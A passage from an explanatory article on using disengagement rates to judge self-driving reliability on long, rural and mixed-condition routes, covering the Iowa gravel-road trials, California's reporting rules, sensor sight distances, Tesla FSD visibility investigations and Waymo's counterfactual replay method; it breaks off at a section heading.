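# Disengagement rates as a measure of self-driving reliability on long, rural and mixed-condition routes

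## What a disengagement is and how it came to be counted

A disengagement is the end of automated driving during a trip, usually because the person behind the wheel takes control. Self-driving developers, licensing agencies and journalists have counted disengagements for more than a decade. Dividing the miles a system drove by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement, which people quote as a measure of reliability and sometimes as evidence that a car could operate without a driver.

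One disengagement happened at dawn on 19 October 2022, on a gravel road in Iowa. A Transit van was driving itself along a 48-mile route for a University of Iowa project on automated driving in rural areas when it met an oncoming pickup on an S-curve on a hill, in glare. People tend to drive down the middle of gravel roads, away from the loose edges, and pull right when they meet someone, so the researchers had shifted the van's path about 18 inches to the left. The van could move sideways around an obstacle, but its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) did not reach far enough ahead to leave much time for that. The supervising driver, who sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, judged the pass unsafe and took control. Five days earlier, the same van had met a large semi on the gravel and got past it without help. *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report* (Carney,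 2024) describes both encounters.

A co-pilot in the van flagged each takeover in the data and recorded the reason by voice. The project's maps also show where the driver took over, and whether by pressing a button or by steering, braking or accelerating. Carney's table of reasons lists the encounter with the pickup as an oncoming vehicle on a gravel road, with a count of one. Elsewhere she counts two takeovers on gravel, so even a careful team's small tally can be inconsistent. A record like this doesn't show whether the van would have passed the pickup safely on its own.

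Other test crews record more. Nvidia, the chipmaker, supplies a kit for developing self-driving cars, and *Developing IncidentUIdroid* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes how Nvidia's crews log a drive. After each disengagement, an on-screen survey asks for the cause, the car's position and how uncomfortable the moment was, and the car cannot return to automated driving until someone submits the answers. The co-pilot can also press a button to log an "event", a manoeuvre that was unpleasant enough to note but is not included in disengagement counts because nobody took over.

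### Takeovers, interventions and two ways of scoring a drive

A *voluntary takeover* is a disengagement that the supervising driver chose to make. In a *forced takeover*, the system gave up control or asked the driver to take it. The Iowa team logged 180 voluntary takeovers and one forced takeover over ten drives. It suspected that electromagnetic interference caused the forced one and shielded the electronics. The word "voluntary" can mislead, because some of these takeovers were urgent. In some cases the van started to move while the light was red, and the driver had to act at once. These count as voluntary because the van would otherwise have carried on. The 37 takeovers made only to park, which the van could not yet do, also count as voluntary.

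*Intervention* is a wider category, covering any human input that corrects the system, including a press of the accelerator that leaves automated driving switched on. Pressing the accelerator in the Iowa van ended automated driving, so it was also a disengagement, but the same press would not be counted as one in a car that kept driving itself. Anyone who quotes an intervention rate therefore has to explain what it includes. When Tesla released version 15 of its driver-assistance software in November 2026, it claimed a 25-fold improvement in its "critical intervention rate" without defining a critical intervention or naming the baseline, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

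Two figures summarise a drive. *Miles per disengagement* is the number of miles the system drove divided by the number of disengagements counted. *Automated share* is the percentage of the route's miles that the system drove. The two figures can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose system A drives 196 miles of a 200-mile route and disengages 28 times, while system B drives only the 120 miles of interstate and disengages twice. A has an automated share of 98% and drives 7 miles per disengagement, while B has a share of 60% and drives 60 miles per disengagement. A looks better to someone who wants to know how much of the trip the system can attempt, and B to someone who wants to know how far it drives before a person takes over, though B's figure leaves out the harder roads.

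In real programmes, too, the share of miles driven automatically and the distance between disengagements can rank systems differently. The Iowa van drove itself for 469.77 of 481.45 miles (97.6%), but with 181 takeovers it averaged only 2.6 miles between them. Waymo (2016), the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, told California that its test cars had driven 635,868 miles automatically and 134,047 manually in a year. Its automated share was lower, at 82.6%, but with 124 reported disengagements it averaged 5,128 automated miles for each one. The size of that gap is unreliable because Waymo counted only the disengagements that California's rule covered and put the full number at "many thousands" a year. Waymo would probably still rank ahead on a full count, since even with 10,000 disengagements it would have driven about 64 miles for each one, some 25 times Iowa's figure.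 Its cars also drove mostly on suburban streets around Mountain View, where they did not have to pass other vehicles on gravel.

### Who has to watch the road

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). For counting disengagements, the important difference between the levels is who has to watch the road.

In a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises the whole time. The driver remains responsible, even though some owners use the system for 95% of their trips, as TechSpot reports in *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print requires even the 93-year-old in one of its own advertisements to watch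 the road. Tesla now sells the system in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

A test vehicle has a safety driver because nobody has yet shown that the system can drive alone, though the developer may intend it to one day. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates the testing of such vehicles in the state, the driver monitors the surroundings, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the system handles the situation. The driver must also be able to take over immediately.

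PJ Media's *‘Good! I Can Drive Again’* (2026) mentions that NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, classes a system as Level 4 if it drives without a human driver within limited operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light for which its developer designed it. Without a safety driver to take over, such a car needs a fallback for when it can no longer drive, such as stopping on the shoulder by itself. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service.

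Takeovers can be counted only while someone supervises the vehicle, because a takeover is something the supervisor does. If a driverless van met the pickup on that gravel curve, with the same glare and hill, nobody would be in the seat to decide that the pass looked bad. The van would get by, stop or hit something. An observer could count crashes and stranded vehicles but not takeovers, so having no takeovers does not show that a driverless car is perfectly reliable.

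California's old reporting rule also applied to driverless test vehicles, and the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) includes 552,895 driverless miles in the year's total. For those vehicles, a disengagement meant that someone or something deactivated the system because safety required it. The report had to identify the party responsible, which could be a remote operator, a passenger or the technology itself. These disengagements don't show how often an attentive driver felt the need to step in, so adding them to the count from vehicles with a driver would produce a number with no clear meaning.

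### From long demonstration drives to annual reports

Before any authority required developers to count disengagements, they described long drives by the share of the distance the machine had handled. The best-known early case is the July 1995 trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego by Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University, in a converted Pontiac minivan called Navlab 5. A video-based program, RALPH, found the centre of the lane from markings, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead. Carnegie Mellon's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) puts the automated distance at 2,800 of 2,850 miles. Automotive IQ's *Top Five* gives the unrounded figures, 2,797 of 2,849, or 98.2%.

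That share covers only steering. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, a detail that *Navlab 5*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, gives in parentheses and that retellings can easily omit. They also had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings, in shadows and when the sun was low. Glare was still one of the problems on the Iowa gravel 27 years later. The share does not show how often they took over, since the 52 miles steered by hand could have been one long stretch or a hundred short takeovers.

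Twenty years later the automotive supplier Delphi sent a car from San Francisco to New York, using software from a Carnegie Mellon spin-off. By the company's own figures, the car covered nearly 3,400 miles, 99% of them "in fully automated mode" (Delphi, 2015). Automation had clearly improved, since people still operated the pedals in 1995, but the automated share had risen only from 98.2% to 99%. The share has very little room to rise once a system can follow a highway, and it doesn't show changes in what the system does during those miles.

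California passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and the testing rules that followed, reprinted by Autoblog (2014), required companies testing on public roads to report disengagements every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined the term more narrowly than everyday usage does. For a car with a test driver, it covered deactivations after a detected failure of the technology and those in which safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control. Companies had to describe the circumstances of the disengagements in plain language, including the type of road and who or what initiated them, and state how many miles each vehicle drove automatically each month.

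Seven manufacturers had to submit their first reports by 1 January 2016, according to Automotive Fleet. With these reports, the state published both numbers needed to rank the companies. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* lists the totals side by side, and the last column here is one total divided by the other.

| Company | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
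|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 14,945 | 260 | 57 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Bosch | 935 | 625 | 1.5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,337 | 967 | 1.4 |
| Tesla | not stated | 0 | cannot be calculated |

Delphi's row covers the year of its coast-to-coast drive. A car that disengaged every 41 miles would do so about 80 times between San Francisco and New York, and if each takeover lasted less than half a mile, the company could still truthfully say the car drove itself for 99% of the distance. A supervising driver can therefore be busy all day even when the automated share is 99%. This calculation is not an estimate of what happened on the trip, since the roads, and perhaps the software, differed from those in the California tests.

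Failures of the technology accounted for 272 of Google's 341 disengagements, so most were forced takeovers, the reverse of the pattern in Iowa. Google said it was not trying to minimise the number of disengagements, because engineers learn from each one, but it also pointed out that its miles between forced takeovers had risen from 785 to 5,318 within a year. Consumer Watchdog, a campaigning non-profit, however, cited the same report to argue that the cars still needed licensed drivers.

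The ranking became a yearly practice. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* compared nine companies' reports for 2016. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the consultant Brad Templeton judged from the figures that only Waymo and its competitor Cruise showed real capability, though he called the statistic "messy". FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020) describes developers' complaints that the reports were neither a relevant nor an accurate way to measure technical progress.

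California never endorsed the ranking. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) repeats that the reports are not designed for comparing companies, and says they leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, commercial operations and every system below Level 3. Level 3 is the lowest level at which the system, while switched on, monitors the road itself. The best-known source of disengagement rates has therefore never covered the out-of-state part of a cross-country drive, or a Tesla owner's commute. In 2026 California stopped requiring companies to report disengagements, having concluded that the count offered little insight into safety.

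## What long, rural and changing roads demand of a self-driving system

Waymo's early test cars in California drove mostly on suburban streets. Rural and cross-country routes make some parts of driving harder and others much easier, so a disengagement rate means little without a description of the roads where it was recorded. Kissel and Tomares (2023) argue in *Bringing Automated Driving Systems to Rural Roadways* that the conditions that make rural driving dangerous for people (unpaved or poorly marked roads, sharp turns, animals, bad weather) appear least in training data, because developers gather most of that data in cities.

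### Missing lines, loose gravel and dust

On a marked road, a system can find the painted lines in the camera image, fit a curve through them and steer down the middle. Many country roads have no centre line, edge line or kerb, but software can still pick out the road surface. Ninan and Rathinam (2022), in *LIDAR data based Segmentation and Localization using Open Street Maps*, labelled 2,818 lidar images by hand, most of them rural, and trained image-recognition models on them. On images held back from training, the best model's outline of the road overlapped the hand-drawn one by 92.5%.

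On a road without lane lines, the right driving position depends on whether anyone is coming the other way, and human drivers settle it by habit and eye contact. The Iowa engineers had to choose a position in advance, and moving the van away from the loose edge left less room for oncoming traffic.

Tyres grip gravel less well than asphalt. At a given speed, halving a car's deceleration doubles its braking distance, so a system that brakes where it would on asphalt will stop too late. A soft shoulder can pull a wheel sideways, and it is a poor place to stop for a car whose fallback is to pull over. On dry days, a vehicle ahead raises dust that blocks cameras and reflects lidar pulses before they reach the vehicle, so the software may detect a solid object that isn't there or lose track of the vehicle.

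### How far a car has to see

A self-driving system has to check longer distances when traffic is faster. Suppose a car is waiting at a stop sign to turn left onto a two-lane road where traffic travels at 55 mph. It has to cross the near lane, enter the far one and pick up speed before another vehicle reaches it. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials, whose design manual US engineers use to lay out junctions, allows a gap of 7.5 seconds for a passenger car making this turn on fairly level ground. At 55 mph, or 24.6 metres a second, traffic covers about 184 metres in that time, so the car has to establish that the road is clear for that distance in both directions.

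A heavy truck accelerates more slowly, so the manual allows it more time. The last column gives the figures for oncoming drivers going 10 mph over the limit.

| Turning vehicle | Gap needed | Distance at 55 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 7.5 s | 184 m | 218 m |
| Single-unit truck | 9.5 s | 234 m | 276 m |
| Tractor-trailer | 11.5 s | 283 m | 334 m |

If the system needs another second to confirm that the road is clear, it has to see about 25 metres further at 55 mph.

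Good sensors barely reach these distances. *Boreas Road Trip* (Lisus, Papais and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-equipped research car at the University of Toronto. Its main lidar has a stated range of 245 metres, which would cover the passenger car's 184 metres but not the tractor-trailer's 283. Its radar has a stated range of 300 metres, which would cover the tractor-trailer's distance with 17 metres to spare, or less than a second of travel. A newer lidar reaches 500 metres but covers only 120 degrees, so if it points forwards it misses traffic approaching from the sides at a junction.

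A sensor's stated range also overstates how far away it can identify objects, because a faint echo can show that something is there at distances where software can't yet tell a car from a road sign. The main lidar produces about 2.2 million points a second over ten rotations and 128 beams, or one point every 0.2 degrees. At 184 metres those points are 67 centimetres apart, so each beam that hits the front of an oncoming car returns about three points. At 283 metres it returns one or two.

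No sensor can detect a car behind a crest, and at some country junctions a hill or a hedge cuts off the view well short of 184 metres. A human driver there edges out and looks again, or pulls out and relies on the other driver to brake. A self-driving car needs some equivalent, or the supervising driver will take over there every time.

Handing control to a person takes even more distance. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates cars that ask their drivers to take over before a highway work zone. The simulator can trigger the request when the distance left falls below the distance the car would travel in the time allowed for the driver to respond, plus its braking distance. With the paper's example values of ten seconds to respond and braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car at 70 mph has to make the request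 about 476 metres before the obstacle. Of the Toronto car's sensors, only the 500-metre lidar could detect the obstacle in time. In practice, the warning would have to come from a roadside sign, a current map or a live data feed.

### Fog, glare and snow

Bad weather shortens all of these distances, by an amount the system may be unable to measure. The road-safety agency NHTSA distinguishes conditions a car can deal with from those it can't fully overcome. Wipers can handle ordinary rain and headlights can handle darkness, but a car cannot clear away fog or airborne dust, and adjusting a camera's exposure helps only so much against a low sun.

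In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in which Teslas were using Full Self-Driving (FSD) in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead, and Tesla added software meant to warn the driver when they cannot see well. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes. In its summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA found that FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. In some of the crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA concluded from Tesla's analysis that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

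The agency then moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in October, estimates the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and describes the investigation as still under way. In July, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The left-turn calculation needs these distances. The agency also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage.

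Disengagement counts can miss the kind of failure seen in these crashes. A system that doesn't recognise that glare has blinded its cameras won't hand control to the driver, so there is no forced takeover. NHTSA thinks the drivers may not have realised that anything was wrong, in which case they wouldn't have taken over voluntarily either. A car can therefore drive many miles and crash without a disengagement before the impact.

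The nine crashes can't be turned into a crash rate, however, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drove in fog or glare. NHTSA says some crashes may also have been missed because Tesla had difficulty labelling its data. The mileage the agency requested in July is broken down by month, driving mode and model, so it would not show whether FSD does worse than people in the same fog.

Lidar, like cameras, can fail without warning. The Iowa team told Kissel and Tomares that ice once formed on their van's lidar as it drove in freezing rain, and the system wrongly reported that there was no traffic around it. Snow covers the road's lines, hides its edges, and forms roadside banks that are missing from a map made on a clear day.

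### Animals, farm machinery and trains

A car travelling at 55 mph reaches a deer that steps out 50 metres ahead in about two seconds. Hard braking on dry asphalt, at about 7 metres per second squared, takes 43 metres, so the system has about 0.3 seconds to detect the animal and apply the brakes if it is to stop in time. To have longer, it has to spot the deer while it is still in the ditch or slow down beforehand, as a careful driver does near woods at dusk. Kissel and Tomares name animals as a gap in the training data but don't measure how often systems miss them.

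Farm machinery is easier to see but hard to pass. Suppose a car at 55 mph overtakes a tractor at 20 mph and has to gain 75 metres on it, counting the tractor's length and a safe margin at each end. The car spends nearly five seconds in the oncoming lane, and in that time it and an oncoming vehicle at the same speed close about 236 metres. The system has to see at least that far past a machine that may be wide enough to block its view, or follow at 20 mph until the supervising driver loses patience and takes over.

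Railway crossings usually have a pair of flashing red lights instead of an ordinary traffic light. Barriers do not always come down, and a freight train can need a mile to stop. In August 2026 the motoring journalist Lei Xing posted a dashcam video of his Tesla approaching a crossing at 9 mph with the lights flashing and a train sounding its horn. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports that the car, running FSD 14.3.7, slowed but then tried to cross, and that Xing braked to keep it off the tracks. The evidence is Xing's account and his video, and it is not clear from the video whether the car would have stopped by itself.

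It was not the first such case. Phonandroid's *Deux ans plus tard, le FSD de Tesla n'a toujours pas réglé* (2026) describes a Tesla that drove through lowered barriers in West Covina, California, in March, and another whose window was hit by a barrier as the car left the tracks in Texas a month later. Jalopnik's *Stopping Safely At A Railroad Crossing Still Too Much* gives the speed as 23 mph in what appears to be the West Covina case. According to Phonandroid, NBC News has counted more than 40 accounts of Teslas in trouble near railway lines. Nobody has a matching count of the crossings that FSD handled properly, so the accounts show that the fault recurs but not how often.

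The West Covina crossing was in a suburb of Los Angeles and had barriers. Many rural crossings have only a sign, so the driver or the system has to look along the track for a train. A train at 60 mph covers 268 metres in ten seconds, so the driver or system has to see about as far as for a tractor-trailer's left turn.

### Maps, satellites and phone signal

Many self-driving systems find their position by comparing sensor readings with a detailed map made in advance. Ninan and Rathinam considered this a poor fit for rural areas, where someone would have to map long roads that few people use. They tried matching lidar scans to OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. In their 2022 results, the average error was about 4 metres when the software started with a rough position and 6.5 metres when it had to search two square kilometres. A US highway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so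 either error could put the car in the wrong lane or off the road. The satellite receiver that provided the reference position was accurate only to about 2 metres.

Lisus and colleagues provide newer evidence on how well a detailed map works on different roads. Between December 2024 and September 2025 they made 60 drives over nine routes, 643 kilometres in all. For each route, software built a map from the first drive, then estimated the car's position on later drives by matching lidar or radar scans to the map. Routes driven in both directions had a map for each direction. The researchers counted a run as successful if the typical error stayed below 3 metres both along and across the road.

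| Route | Successful lidar runs | Successful radar runs |
|---|---|---|
| Suburban and industrial streets | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Forest | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Farmland | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Tunnel | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Skyway (highway) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Regional highway | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Freeway | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Lidar succeeded on 10 of 12 rural runs but only 5 of 17 highway runs. To locate the car, the software needs surroundings that differ from one point to the next. A tunnel wall looks the same every few metres, and leafy verges give inconsistent landmarks. Flat fields have few landmarks, which probably explains the four radar failures on farmland.

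Lidar located the vehicle on its map on all nine runs, even though the researchers followed another vehicle closely on half of the farm drives so that it would raise dust. That task is easier than detecting a tractor inside the dust cloud. Snow made the location estimates less accurate, mainly in height. When the team used a clear-day map after a snowstorm had left banks along suburban streets, the average height error rose from 3 to 19 centimetres, while the sideways error rose only from 1.4 to 2.5.

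These figures call for caution because Lisus and colleagues had tuned the software almost entirely on suburban and industrial streets, and they left out their city-centre route, where tall buildings made the reference positions unreliable. They also tested lidar and radar separately, while a production system can combine them with cameras and satellite positioning. A related test of software that tracks the car's movement without a map suggests how much tuning matters. The only program that succeeded on all 60 drives was one whose developers had used early data from the same project, though it also measured speed directly from the radar signal, which works even in featureless places.

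Satellite positioning can help where scan matching fails, but it is also less accurate in some places. The reference positions in the Toronto data, which combine satellite signals with motion sensors, agreed within 3 centimetres between drives on most routes. They differed by up to 40 centimetres in the forest, far from the nearest ground station that corrects the signal, and by up to 80 centimetres among tall buildings.

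A moving car often receives those corrections over the mobile network, and remote staff need the same network to see through its cameras. To map where such support exists, Virginia Tech's transportation institute (VTTI) worked with Pronto, a developer of self-driving trucks, which sent a vehicle with automated driving equipment across the United States in late 2021. VTTI's *Cross Country Dataset for ADS-Equipped Trucks* (2021) explains that the partners began using the data to score stretches of highway for road quality, mobile coverage and GPS coverage. The scores were prototypes and came from one company's system on major freight routes, so a tester today would have to measure again, particularly on back roads. The approach is still sound because it describes the road before anyone counts takeovers on it.

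A car that stops where there is no cell signal may wait a long time for help. Kissel and Tomares recommend that a trained team travel with the vehicle, because hardware and software can fail without prompt warning. A stranded test car in a city usually blocks slow traffic until a colleague arrives, but on a two-lane road with no shoulder and traffic moving at 55 mph, it is a hazard until it is moved.

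### What length adds

A long trip combines conditions that short tests keep apart. Navlab 5's 2,850-mile trip would take 47.5 hours at a steady 60 mph, so even a crew that drove in shifts without stopping would drive through at least one night. Anyone heading west drives into the low sun every clear evening. In spring or autumn, the same trip can include desert heat and mountain snow. States maintain their own highways and counties maintain many smaller roads, so lane markings can get worse at a border even where the landscape stays the same.

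Dirt, insects and road salt collect on sensors over hours of driving. A test that starts each morning with clean sensors and lasts an hour or two may end before the build-up matters. If the crew on a long drive cleans the sensors at every charging or fuel stop, it should log that too, since a car with nobody on board would need another way to clean them. The supervising driver also tires over a long drive.

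Longer drives are also more likely to include rare events. An event that happens on average once in 1,000 miles has about a 5% chance of occurring on one drive of the Iowa route and a 95% chance on a 3,000-mile crossing. A crossing would include about three such events on average, which is enough to reveal a bad weakness but too few to show that the system handles them reliably. These probabilities assume that events are spread evenly along the road, which they usually aren't, since deer gather near woods at dusk and ice forms on bridges first.

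### What is easier than in a city

Most of the hard cases do not occur on a dry interstate. A median or barrier separates the two directions, vehicles enter and leave by ramps, and there are normally no pedestrians, cyclists or driveways. The system never has to make the left turn that needed 184 metres of clear road. VTTI wrote that interstate freight is generally agreed to be one of the most promising uses of automated driving, and the early long drives are consistent with that view.

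Even the poor highway results from Toronto seem less serious when errors along the road and across it are considered separately. On the tunnel runs that radar completed, the average error was 89 centimetres along the road but only 10 across it. A car can stay in its lane without an exact position along the tunnel, but it needs one by the time it reaches an exit.

Highway speeds also affect any rate per mile. The Toronto car averaged 13.2 km/h on the city-centre route and 61.8 km/h on the freeway. A system that disengaged exactly once an hour on both routes would average almost five times as many miles per disengagement on the freeway, without driving any better.

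Mistakes at highway speed are worse, however. A car at 70 mph carries more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30, and a stopped vehicle or a closed lane leaves it little time to react. Highway driving also gets harder in bad weather. Snow hides lane lines and lengthens braking distances on an interstate as it does on any other road, and the surrounding traffic is faster.

### What to record about a route

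Before testing, someone should drive the route by hand and note its features mile by mile. The testers can then sort the miles into road groups, which are classes of road or conditions such as dry interstate or gravel, and count miles and disengagements separately for each group. Weather, light and roadworks change between drives, so the crew has to log them on every drive.

| Feature | What to write down |
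|---|---|
| Surface | Miles of asphalt, concrete, gravel and dirt, with loose or broken stretches |
| Lines and edges | Road width, and where lines or kerbs are missing or worn |
| Shoulder | Paved, gravel, soft or none, and the distance between safe places to stop |
| Speed and view | The limit, the real speed of traffic, and the clear view in metres at each junction, crest and bend |
| Junctions | Left turns across traffic without a signal, roundabouts, highway ramps |
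| Railway crossings | Barriers, lights or only a sign, and the view along the track |
| Animals and farm traffic | Known crossing places, open grazing, planting and harvest dates |
| Roadworks | Closed or shifted lanes, with dates |
| Weather and light | Season, altitude, visibility, hours of darkness, stretches that face a low sun |
| Maps | The date of the last survey for each stretch, and what has changed since |
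| Signals | Miles without mobile coverage, and places where trees, tunnels or buildings block satellites |
| Help | The time a crew needs to reach the most remote point, and where it can clean the sensors |

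## Deciding which takeovers to count

After dividing a route into road groups, a tester has to decide which takeovers to count against the miles in each group. This choice can change the disengagement rate more than improvements in the driving can.

The crew should log every takeover and leave out the irrelevant ones later, because it can't recover an entry that nobody made. But it should write down the rule for which ones count before the drive, so that nobody picks the rule knowing which one gives the best number.

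### Who, why, how urgent and whether planned

The log should record whether the driver or the system ended automated driving. Counting only takeovers forced by the system favours a system that misses its own failures, as Tesla's did in glare, because better detection would raise the count.

The reason recorded for a takeover should describe what the car did or was about to do. "Driver uncomfortable" is a poor entry, and so is one that fits any event. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) analyses the 6,584 disengagement reports that companies filed with California for 2023. One entry it reproduces gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue". It helps to keep both the reason the driver gave at the time and the one the engineers found in the data. A driver may brake for a deer, believing the car hasn't detected it, when the data show that the car had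 already begun to slow.

Urgency is easier to compare between crews if they record the car's speed and its distance from the stopping point at the moment of takeover. A car travelling at 55 mph that is 100 metres from a stop sign has to brake at about 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. At 50 metres it has to brake at about 6, which is close to the limit of about 7 on dry asphalt and probably beyond the limit on loose gravel. Drivers would write "did not slow for stop sign" in both cases, so the note alone would not show that the second was an emergency.

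Planned takeovers, such as those at the end of the route, at a fuel stop or for parking, happen however well the system drives. In Iowa, parking accounted for a fifth of all takeovers. Testers can reasonably leave planned takeovers out of the rate if they say so when they publish it and report how many they excluded. But if they claim that the car can complete a trip by itself, parking takeovers count, because parking is part of the trip.

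Some planned takeovers should also be counted. A driver who switches the system off before every gravel stretch has planned those takeovers, but only because the system can't drive on gravel. A workable test is whether the driver would still have taken over at that point if the system had been perfect. Drivers would still take over to refuel, but not for gravel, so the gravel takeovers belong in the count.

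One fault can also produce several entries. Ward reproduces a report in which the car went into a fallback state immediately after the driver switched on automated driving. If the driver tries to switch it on three times on the same bend, the log should have three entries with a shared event number, so that an analyst can count either takeovers or faults.

### A record that allows more than one count

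The example in the last column is invented.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time, stamped automatically when automated driving ends | 14 October, 17:42:08 |
| Place | Coordinates and direction of travel | 41.5312, −91.6047, west |
| Road group | The group from the route description | Gravel |
| Weather and light | Conditions at that moment | Dry, dust, low sun ahead |
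| Software version | The exact build, and the date of the map | Build 212, map from May |
| Initiator | System, driver, passenger or remote operator, and which control they used | Driver, brake pedal |
| Planned | Yes or no, with an event number for repeats | No, event 17 |
| Reason | What the car did or was about to do | Did not slow for a tractor leaving a field |
| Urgency | Speed, and distance to the hazard | 48 mph, 60 metres |
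| Outcome on replay | Contact, no contact or not run | Contact at 12 mph |

Nvidia's system is a good model for collecting takeover data without distracting anyone. Mehta and colleagues describe how the co-pilot presses a button to flag an uncomfortable manoeuvre, the software stores the time, and the co-pilot fills in the details afterwards. The list of causes for a disengagement includes "End of Drive" as well as "Safety Issue", so routine takeovers stay in the data and an analyst can filter them out.

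The log also needs the automated miles for each road group. California's 2023 form asked whether a disengagement happened on an interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or in a parking facility. But companies reported their miles only by vehicle and month, so a rural disengagement rate couldn't be calculated from the reports. The form also had no field for the time of day, the weather or the software version. If a crew receives a software update halfway through a long trip, it can't tell which version was running during a takeover unless the log records it.

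### Replaying a drive without the takeover

Filling in the record's last field requires a *counterfactual replay*, a simulation of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes the five steps Waymo used to replay takeovers from the 6.1 million miles its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained supervising drivers.

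1. Engineers load the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover into a simulator, together with its recorded sensor data.
2. The driving software controls the simulated car for the next few seconds as if nobody had touched the controls. Waymo used the version that was on the car that day, because its engineers had used these same takeovers to improve later versions.
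3. The engineers check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user, whose movements they take from the recording. If it doesn't, they record no contact.
4. If the two overlap, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person brakes or swerves to avoid a collision, after a realistic delay.
5. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate the likely injuries from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

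The fourth step is necessary because the other people in the recording were reacting to what the car actually did. In the paper's example, the software slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The supervising driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the replay, the simulated car slows and the recorded car behind hits it. A real driver would probably have braked, and the model adds that reaction.

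When Waymo replayed takeovers in simulation, 29 ended in contact. In 27 of these, the takeover had prevented contact. The other two were real collisions that happened despite a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it. Five of the 29 would probably have set off an airbag, and none was likely to cause severe injuries. The cars also had 18 other real contacts, one of them during 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel.

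More than 99.9% of Waymo's disengagements led to no simulated contact. If that percentage refers to the same miles, the 27 that did lead to one were less than 0.1% of the total, so drivers took over more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles on average. Simulated contacts occurred about once every 210,000 miles, so the same cars in the same year had roughly a thousand takeovers for each simulated contact. Waymo counted every end of automated driving as a disengagement, which Schwall and colleagues note is broader than California's definition.

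### What replay assumes and where it is weak

Replaying a takeover in simulation requires guessing how other people would have reacted. Waymo calibrated its models of human responses on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, but each model gives only one response to a given situation, while real drivers vary in how quickly they notice and react. In one simulated crash, a car was coming the wrong way at night, and the engineers assumed that its driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react. The simulated Waymo stopped in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. If the engineers had assumed that the driver would swerve, the event might have counted as no contact.

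Schwall and colleagues say that errors can go either way, since some simulated collisions would not have happened and some drivers in the "no contact" cases might have been distracted at the wrong moment. But the procedure favours "no contact" because the engineers apply a model of human behaviour only after they find an overlap, so the model can only remove collisions. The simulation leaves out a driver who would have misread the automated car's hesitation and pulled out in front of it.

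The method also has weaknesses that matter more on rural roads than in Phoenix. Waymo's cars drove on roads with limits of up to 45 mph. On gravel at 55 mph, a small error in the simulator's figure for tyre grip can change whether the simulated car stops in time. Replaying a takeover for a deer requires a model of what the deer does next. The engineers did not simulate second impacts, which might be worse than the first if a car is pushed into an oncoming lane at high speed. The sensors recorded the road from the car's actual path, so the data become a poorer match for what the simulated car would sense as it moves away from that path, particularly near a crest or a tall hedge.

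Counting only takeovers that would have ended in a collision also misses some mistakes. When the Iowa van started to move on a red light, a replay with an empty junction would have shown no collision, even though the van would have run the light. Waymo looked for near misses as well as collisions in its replays, and anyone who copies the method should do the same.

Most people who judge a self-driving system can't use replay, because it requires the developer's software and the full sensor recording. A journalist or owner who tests a Tesla should enter "not run" rather than "no contact", and rely on the speed and distance in the urgency field.

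### One log under three rules

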